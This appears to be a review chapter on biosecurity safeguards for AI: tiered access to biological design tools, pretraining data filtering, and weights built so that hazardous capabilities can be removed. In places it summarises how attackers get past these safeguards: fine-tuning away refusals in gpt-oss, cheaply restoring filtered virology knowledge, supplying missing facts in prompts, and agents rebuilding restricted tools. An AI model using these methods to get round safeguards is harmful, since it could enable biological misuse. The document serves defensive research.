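Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with the rating, but many developers don't have access to one. An academic who wants to publish openly also has an incentive to choose a low rating. RAND is building a calculator that will help developers assess their own tools, though it won't certify them as safe.

### A gene-therapy virus at level 3

The level 3 example is a tool for adeno-associated viruses, the gene-therapy carriers in Anthropic's viral-shell test. Some patients are already immune to the virus, which can stop the therapy from working, so the tool designs variants that existing immunity won't recognise. The ability to evade immunity would be alarming in a dangerous virus, but the tool is at level 3 rather than level 4 because it is unlikely to work on other viruses.

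Suppose a new doctoral student wants to use the tool. For API access, the host confirms her university email address and affiliation. She doesn't have to explain what she wants to do. To download the model, she has to prove her identity more firmly, for instance in a video call, and show that she belongs to the scientific community. She has no publications yet, but her university's research mission or a reasonable explanation could be enough to show this. She also completes a training course, if one exists, and accepts a licence that forbids her to share the model.

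A hobbyist with no affiliation would not be allowed to use the API or download the model. If he belonged to a community laboratory, the host could accept his membership as an affiliation and give him API access, but he would need stronger evidence to download the model.

Suppose the developer finds that the tool also works on viruses that cause serious disease, and moves it to level 4. To keep using the API, the student now has to pass the checks that used to apply to downloads. To download the model, she needs a specific project, supported by evidence such as a grant award or a supervisor who can confirm the plan. If she is only exploring an idea, she can still do that through the API.

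The developer can apply the new rules to API users immediately by suspending their accounts until they pass the extra checks, but not to people who downloaded the model at level 3, because they already have it. If a developer is unsure how risky a tool will turn out to be, it is safer to start with the API and allow downloads later.

### Broad models at level 2

The framework is harder to apply to biological foundation models, which learn from very large collections of protein or genome sequences much as language models learn from text. The level 2 rule would let anyone use an unvalidated model through an API, but would require identification and an affiliation to download it. Developers have openly released some of these models, including Evo 2 and ESM3-open, after leaving out some data on viruses. They could argue that this omission puts their models at level 1. The framework doesn't settle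 this, because it rates models by what they can do, and a broad model may still perform well on material left out of its training data.

Level 2 may also be too low. Carter and Butchello list good performance across many organisms as a reason to raise the level, yet they rank their broad model below a tool that works on a single virus, apparently because nobody has tested the broad model's designs in a laboratory. But someone other than the developer can test those designs after the release. Researchers have already used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and the viruses they built from those genomes worked. If an experiment like this raised a published model to level 3, the developer could restrict only its next version.

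Many of the interviewees thought the level 2 check would add little burden for users, and researchers already register with an institutional email address to use GISAID, a database of influenza genomes. The check would discourage anonymous downloads and leave a record of who has the model. But it would hardly stop a malicious person who works at a university, and a single leaked copy would make it pointless.

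### Agents that use several tools

The framework rates each tool separately, but an attacker could combine several. AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with other software, make this easier. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes how an agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the results, all of which used to require an expert. The brief cites a RAND study in which agents could already do the initial steps of selecting and operating several biological tools.

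Agents might also get around access restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they could build an approximation of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or help a user restore a capability that the developer filtered out. If they can do this well, the checks at levels 3 and 4 will delay an attacker less than the framework assumes. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary and doesn't report that anyone has rebuilt a dangerous tool this way.

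This concern makes hosted access more attractive than downloads, since a host can look for automated use. A few of NTI's interviewees thought that an API with basic user checks would keep some bots out. The companies behind the agents also have to help with monitoring, because they can track which tools an agent calls and what code it runs, while the developer of a single tool sees only the queries that reach its own server.

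### AlphaFold 3, Microsoft and CEPI

Google DeepMind had separated API users from downloaders before NTI proposed its framework. Its AlphaFold 3, developed with its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules and how they interact. At first, outsiders could use it only through a web server. According to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, a repost of a *Nature* report, the company wanted to balance research access against commercial interests. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the results without the code or the weights, and DeepMind soon promised to release more.

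Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Anyone may download the code for non-commercial purposes, but they must request the weights. Under the terms of Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form, the company decides at its sole discretion, usually within two or three business days, and people may use only a copy that comes directly from Google. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists universities, non-profit organisations, and journalism and government bodies among those eligible.

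Like the framework, these rules give easy access to a server and set stricter conditions for the weights. But they separate commercial users from non-commercial ones, which has little to do with the danger of an attack. Even a drug company with excellent security can't have the weights. A tool that predicts molecular interactions also closely resembles the framework's example of a level 1 tool, and anyone may download tools at that level. The companies published an assessment of misuse risks, but the restrictions seem to owe more to Isomorphic's business than to those risks.

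Isomorphic has not released its more powerful successor to AlphaFold, as Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported. Governments and non-profit organisations could still benefit from it in an outbreak. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says Isomorphic has set up a unit to design treatments and other countermeasures for these groups using the system.

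Microsoft had a clearer security reason to restrict access. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft's researchers tested whether AI tools could disguise such sequences well enough to get past the screening. Some of the study's data and tools could help people evade the screening. Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access to them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), as Carter and Butchello report.

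One of their case studies, an unnamed organisation with similar material, shows how such tiers might work. It planned to check each person's identity, affiliation with the life sciences and stated reason for wanting the material, then decide which files they could have. Each person would also sign an agreement that varied with the files. Tiers suit this kind of material well because relatively few people build and run DNA screening, and they are the ones who most need it.

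CEPI, the vaccine coalition, wants to use tiers for a much larger group. Its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine would use AI agents to connect data and tools for every stage of vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to applying for regulatory approval. Researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world would use it, with stricter verification for riskier data and tools. Carter and Olsen say in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that the same tiers will protect patients' genetic data and companies' proprietary designs. This could make the checks easier to accept, since many users will have to sign legal agreements anyway.

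CEPI's plan doesn't yet show that the framework works. Technical development has just begun, and Carter, who co-wrote the framework, advises CEPI on biosecurity. The hardest test will be an outbreak, when CEPI would have to verify unfamiliar users in many countries within days.

### Checks modelled on banking

The framework leaves the host of a tool to judge each user, which is difficult for a small laboratory. Feldman and colleagues propose to give much of this work to the user's employer. They borrow from the "know your customer" rules against money laundering, under which banks verify who their customers are and then watch for suspicious transactions. Their scheme has three tiers, all of which apply to the same user:

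- **Institutional vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms their identity and purpose. The host decides which institutions it trusts, and asks more of them for riskier tools. It excludes anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
- **Output screening.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a result doesn't fit the researcher's declared purpose, the host can freeze it until a person has reviewed it.
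- **Monitoring over time.** The host looks for patterns, such as repeated flags or a change in the kind of work. Only a person can decide to suspend an account.

A user's declared purpose makes imperfect screening more useful. For example, suppose a researcher working on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, but a reviewer sees that they fit the project and lets the work continue. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes (the DNA in a cell's energy-producing parts) got the same results, the reviewer would investigate further.

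An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse tools could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that someone banned from one tool couldn't move to another. A shared list would make bans much more effective, but it would also make mistakes worse, because an innocent researcher could lose access everywhere. Feldman and colleagues want the list to include only documented violations, but leave the appeals process to each host.

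They admit that the scheme does nothing about open-source tools and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. An insider at a respected laboratory could also pass the checks and misuse the tool slowly. They expect the scheme to work best against lone actors, many of whom would have no institution willing to vouch for them.

They also say that the scheme would add little inconvenience for researchers, since they already need approval for grants and laboratory work. That is plausible at a large university with staff to process the requests, but they haven't tested it. The scheme would also depend at first on hosts and universities volunteering, whereas the law requires banks to check their customers.

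### Who pays for the checks

The organisations in NTI's case studies found managed access expensive. Someone has to build the system and verify users for as long as the tool exists, which is hard for a university laboratory where people often leave after a few years. Hosting a model means paying for cloud computing. Smaller organisations also cited legal fees, because no standard licence exists for this kind of access. A foundation that shares biological datasets spent significant time and money on agreements that suited each contributor.

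Two US national laboratories had few of these problems because they already had computers, lawyers and procedures for vetting collaborators. But one of them had trouble publishing results from its detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. It had restricted the model to federal agencies, and only a few journals would accept work based on a model that other scientists couldn't obtain. Most scientific journals and many research funders require open data and tools, so a scientist who follows the framework may have to negotiate with an editor over what to withhold.

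*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports, from first-hand experience on academic promotion committees, that these committees reward open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value open-source software at all, and most still wouldn't see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A young scientist who restricts a tool would therefore do extra work for less credit. This is a serious problem for a voluntary framework, because many of the newest tools come from universities.

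Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where none exist. A platform could verify a user once for many tools and give editors and reviewers full access when they need it. But it would be expensive to run, and not everyone would trust it. Scientists abroad might avoid one run by the US government. One interviewee said that some researchers may be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their subject could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

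### Whom the checks leave out

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, who have official email addresses, long publication lists and biosafety offices. A capable scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have none of these, although that laboratory could be the first to encounter a new virus. The interviewees raised this problem repeatedly, particularly for the Global South. Participants at CEPI's meetings also asked for criteria that account for local circumstances, and for oversight by bodies that represent the users.

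The framework lets a host accept other evidence, such as membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of someone's affiliation. One interviewee wanted a person to make these decisions instead of software. Flexible rules are fairer to unusual applicants but easier to cheat, because a plausible explanation is easier to invent than a publication record. Human reviewers also cost more than an automatic email check.

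Carter and Butchello also reply that hosted access can let more people use a tool. Many scientists would need more computing power and a simpler interface to run a downloaded model, and an API can provide both. Several interviewees gave the Galaxy Hub, a collection of hosted bioinformatics resources, as an example.

This reply is strongest at level 2, where anyone can use the API without any check, including people who might not have been able to run the tool themselves. At levels 3 and 4, an API helps only those the host admits, so the scientist at the new laboratory may still have to find an established institution to vouch for her. The benefit also depends on someone paying for the servers, since high fees would exclude many of the same people.

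## Open weights trained without data from a dangerous domain

Managed access depends on checking the user, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. With data filtering, the developer instead leaves one subject out of the training data, so later users have little to recover. Because everyone gets the same model, the developer can't make exceptions. A hosted model can answer a vetted virologist and refuse everyone else, but a model that never learned virology can't help the virologist either.

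Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers therefore have to filter the data before pretraining starts. If they later find that the filter missed something, the only thorough remedy is to train the model again.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on biology. As a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioweapons. It comes with 24,453 scientific documents on the same subjects. The facts in WMDP-Bio are fairly harmless, but a model that knows them probably knows more dangerous things too.

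The filter had two stages. In the first, software searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the WMDP documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data. This search needed only ordinary processors. In the second stage, a small language model checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as being about the dangerous subjects. It had been trained to tell the difference on about 198,000 labelled examples, which included ordinary biology.

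Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, less than 1% of the computation needed to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, which eliminated 8.4% of the main training set.

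### What the filtered models knew

A model that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, when random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test that never showed the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, though some safeguards added after pretraining lowered scores more than filtering did.

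The researchers found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. This doesn't show that the filter spared ordinary biology. "Pathogen" was one of the blocked terms, so the strictest version of the filter must have removed many harmless medical documents. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and a small loss might matter more to a developer competing for users.

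### How much retraining they resisted

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the safeguards of this kind that were tested alongside them. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Companies often fine-tune open models for their own work, so a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning is useful even without an attacker.

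The experiment supports a weaker claim than co-author Stephen Casper's statement, in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The attackers trained it on 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing, and they treat it as enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

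An attacker who wanted to train the model on the missing domain would probably find the text harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are harmless substitutes for the dangerous material an attacker would need. The difficulty of getting the text might stop an amateur. It is a smaller obstacle for a state weapons programme, which already employs people who could write or select the material, but such a programme also needs the model less.

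### When the prompt contains the missing information

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such a passage, so filtering gives little protection against anything that is easy to look up. The researchers point out that the user could run the same search without the model, but language models are good at explaining results that the user might not understand.

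Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, helped with this weakness. Models trained this way failed the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with data filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

On a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model's training data, then connect the model to a database of dual-use biology only for trusted users. The vetted virologist would regain access to this knowledge, and it would never be in the weights for someone to steal.

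The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, on the theory that it would be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with biological language and better at guessing.

### Removing words instead of documents

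A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in a document about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. One version kept the unwanted tokens in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

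Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents produced a gap of about 30 times. Both gaps widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger ones. But the figure of 7,000 is based on how well the model predicts medical text, and doesn't mean that its abilities fell 7,000-fold.

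Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would have the opposite effect, because a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. To make a billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced the model's other knowledge, though this trade-off improved with model size. If the twentyfold increase also applied to the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing cost would rise from $50 to only about $1,000, so finding the extra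 text might be the larger obstacle.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight models less thoroughly, then tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It published the two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets.

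Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, then attacked the larger model themselves. They imagined a skilled opponent who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Their attack had two parts:

- **Removing the refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It kept its general abilities.
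- **Adding skill.** For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

One test used questions written by experts about each stage of creating a biological threat. The published model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after the attack it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

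To decide whether to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI compared the altered version with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point in one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse in the others. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also compared the altered version with open models already available from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. At least one of them came close to the altered gpt-oss in most of the biology tests, so OpenAI concluded that publication would add little risk.

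SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before publication. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses, because an attacker will modify that version. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in comparing a new model with existing open models. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more capable than the last, every release looks acceptable, yet together they can still reach a dangerous level. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. The test would then count against publication, unless the developer had a safeguard that survived the attack.

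OpenAI's filtering doesn't seem to have been such a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not reduced the biology data. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as you would expect from its general ability. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model can probably learn most of them from half the data. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in other ways.

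Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker who added the biology data back might gain little, but they did not test this. They also list restoring the filtered documents as one of the ways an attacker might outdo them.

Other developers say less about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell a well-filtered open model from a badly filtered one. BioTIER can't reliably distinguish them, because it measures only willingness to answer.

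### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Biological data is easier to filter because public databases already label each sequence with the organism it comes from. The developers of two large biological models used these labels to leave out viruses, because they wanted to publish the weights without helping people design dangerous ones. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but excluded those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3-open's developers trained it on proteins but excluded a large set of viral ones.

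The exclusions had the intended effect. Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3-open became substantially worse at similar predictions for viral proteins but stayed nearly as good for other proteins.

Researchers who study viruses for good reasons lost the same abilities. A vaccine developer, like an attacker, wants to know which mutations will let a virus escape existing immunity. Evo 2's training data also excludes the adeno-associated viruses used in gene therapy, because they infect human cells. The exclusion has little effect on biologists who work on crops or bacteria.

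Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect more closely by training their own versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, with and without viral proteins. They compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. In the model with 650 million parameters, the loss for viral proteins was 0.068, which was smaller but still statistically significant. The loss was not significant in the three smaller models.

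The loss varied widely between viruses. The largest clear loss was a 0.342 fall in correlation for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018. Influenza is one of the most likely causes of a pandemic, so an exclusion like this one could hold back HIV research while giving almost no protection against a more worrying virus. The influenza result comes from nine sets of measurements in one type of model, and Evo 2 might behave differently.

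Later work found such exclusions largely reversible, because fine-tuning on the missing sequences restores most of the lost ability at modest cost.

### Five levels for new pathogen data

An attacker needs suitable data to undo the exclusion, so some researchers want to restrict the data itself. Doni Bloomfield and others proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in the journal *Science* in February 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* presents them as a complement to NTI's risk levels, which cover access to the finished tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the data at each level and possible controls.

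| Level | Data | Access | Additional technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | Data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, watermarks that help trace leaks |
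| 3 | Data on how viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance | Stricter identity checks and a record of where data came from and went |

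The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers don't correspond. The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which connects a virus's genes to what the virus does. Researchers get this data from experiments, for instance by making thousands of mutations in a protein and measuring the effect of each. This is slow and expensive, so fewer people have the data and it is easier to control than a list of sequences.

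At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their software to the data instead of downloading it. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, using OpenSAFELY. Staff or software would check any results before researchers could take them out. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to export the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so it could not become an open-weight model. Developers could then publish other models with less worry, because an attacker would have trouble finding hazardous data to fine-tune them on.

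The rules would apply only to new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with authority over both private companies and government-funded researchers. Scientists would use a simple tool to classify their data before collecting it. They would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The deadline is meant to avoid the delays seen with human genetic data, where committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on an access request.

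### Objections to restricting the data

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs functional data to learn the most dangerous abilities, but admit this may be wrong. Several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can learn the other dangerous abilities from sequences too, the strictest controls would protect data that an attacker doesn't need.

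Sequences would be much harder to restrict because so many are already public. The viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues left out of their models' training data, and later used to restore the missing capability, came from a public database. A rule for new data can't make those proteins private again. Such a rule would slowly become more useful as scientists produced better data, and would be most useful for kinds of experiments that nobody has done yet.

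Outbreaks are another difficulty. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a tension between access controls and the need to share data fast. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists may need to compare data with colleagues abroad to recognise it. Data released in an emergency also stays public afterwards, as published weights do.

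The system would be expensive because the secure environments need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use. Some of the proposed controls, such as watermarks that survive editing, don't work reliably yet. The plan also depends on every country with significant biological research adopting similar rules, since a single country's rules would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kind of data.

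*Position* (2026), subtitled "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", argues that a government could use the same filtering methods to remove a historical event or a political viewpoint from a model. Keyword filters are good at removing specific facts, and newer filters based on language models can remove more abstract ideas. A model that never learned about a massacre may give a confident but incomplete history, without the refusal that would tell the user the topic is off limits. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents because a collection of dangerous texts would be useful to an attacker.

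### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, and less well against general tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is precise, and a model is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory method from novels and news articles.

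Hacking depends more on general skill. A programmer who understands how a program handles memory can see where it might fail, and a model learns this from ordinary code, bug reports and software updates. Removing hacking tutorials would leave most of that material, and removing the rest would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Filtering also gives less protection when the prompt supplies the missing facts. This is a bigger problem for hacking because an attacker's most useful information is often the target's own code, which an agent can read as it works.

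The gpt-oss tests offer some indirect evidence about filtering out cybersecurity data, although Wallace and colleagues added security training instead of removing it. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, and its web searches turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Extra training on hacking produced at most a slight gain. Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These faults also make the model worse at ordinary programming, so developers have good reason to fix them, and doing so would make the model better at hacking.

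Biology may lose some of its advantage as models improve. A model that can reason from ordinary biology as well as Anthropic's models did in the viral-shell test might work out some of the knowledge that a filter removed. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filters instead became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model was small enough to run on a laptop.

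## Weights built so that one capability can be removed or locked

A developer that filters virology out of its training data would have to train a second model on the complete data to serve approved virologists, and a third if it wanted to treat cybersecurity separately. This is far too expensive for the largest models, so several research groups have tried to use one training run to produce both a public version that lacks a dangerous capability and a restricted version that has it.

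Most of these methods collect the model's knowledge of a subject in a small part of the network, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights. Tiered Language Models, proposed in June 2026, instead leave the capability in the published weights and lock it with a secret key.

### Collecting a subject in parameters that the developer can delete

After each prediction in training, the software changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. The gradient determines how far each parameter moves and in which direction. Normally any text can change any parameter, so knowledge of virology ends up spread across the network, mixed with everything else.

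In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to control where a model stores what it learns. When the model trains on a chosen subject, their method blocks or weakens the gradient outside a designated region, so that mainly this region learns from the text. To test whether this could remove a subject from a language model, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons, directed the learning from the woodland stories into them, deleted them after training, and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model to repair the damage.

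Filtering out the woodland stories resisted retraining better than gradient routing when every story was labelled, but gradient routing removed more of the subject when some labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues attribute this second result to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds up knowledge of woodland in the designated region. That knowledge also helps the model predict the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. With data filtering, the model learns normally from any story the filter misses.

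They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, by steering 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the region damaged the model badly, and its error rose more on ordinary web text than on biology papers. They then repaired the model with more web text and retrained it on two biology documents, as an attacker might. Its error was still 0.182 above the original level on biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. Some virology knowledge therefore stayed lost, although retraining on only two documents is a very mild attack.

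### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage, called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

- **Text labelled as the restricted subject** passes through the whole network but changes only the designated parameters.
- **Text that is clearly about something else** passes through the network with the designated parameters set to zero, so the other parameters learn to work without them.
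- **Text that the labels don't settle** trains the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the designated parameters to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they designated one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered text, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

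Selective gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. However, the model learned general knowledge only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model until it was as good at biology as one trained on everything. This took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for the strictly filtered model. That is about two-thirds of the biology in the original training text, so an attacker would need a large collection of biology text. A model treated with RMU, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a subject, needed only 13 million tokens.

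A second experiment tested the effect of missing labels. The researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Larger models retained less of the unlabelled material, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect the method to share a weakness of data filtering, which is that a user can still put the missing information in the prompt.

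### How good the restricted version is

These tests concern the public version. Approved users depend on the complete model's knowledge of the subject before the developer deletes anything, and Shilov and colleagues found a trade-off there. The table shows each version's knowledge of biology as the share of an ordinary model's training computation needed to reach the same level.

| How strictly the method steers biology | Restricted version | Public version |
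|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15% | 1% |
| Looser settings | 70% | 12% |

With the default settings, the biologist's version is barely useful. Looser settings make it fairly capable but leave more biology in the public version than filtering does (about 5%).

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM, a method designed to produce several good versions of a model at once. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Virology text, for example, always trains the virology module, and in about half the batches it also trains the main network. A developer can then switch each module on or off.

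Researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Versions with different modules removed had nearly the same knowledge and gaps as models trained separately on filtered data. One training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed, and the results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Because the modules work in any combination, a developer could give a vaccine laboratory a model with knowledge of virology but not cybersecurity, as Anthropic does by relaxing one classifier and leaving the other on.

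GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the removed capability.

### Adding a removable part to an existing model

Gradient routing, selective gradient masking and GRAM all require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts open-weight models that have already been trained. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

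REX copies experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, adding eight new experts to every layer. It weakens the originals and continues training, with hazardous text changing only the new experts and general text changing only the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU, an unlearning method, to remove some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models tested, show how much depends on the added experts. Random guessing would score 25% on either hazard test.

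| Test | With the added experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, after removing biology | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), same models | 80.1% | 77.2% |
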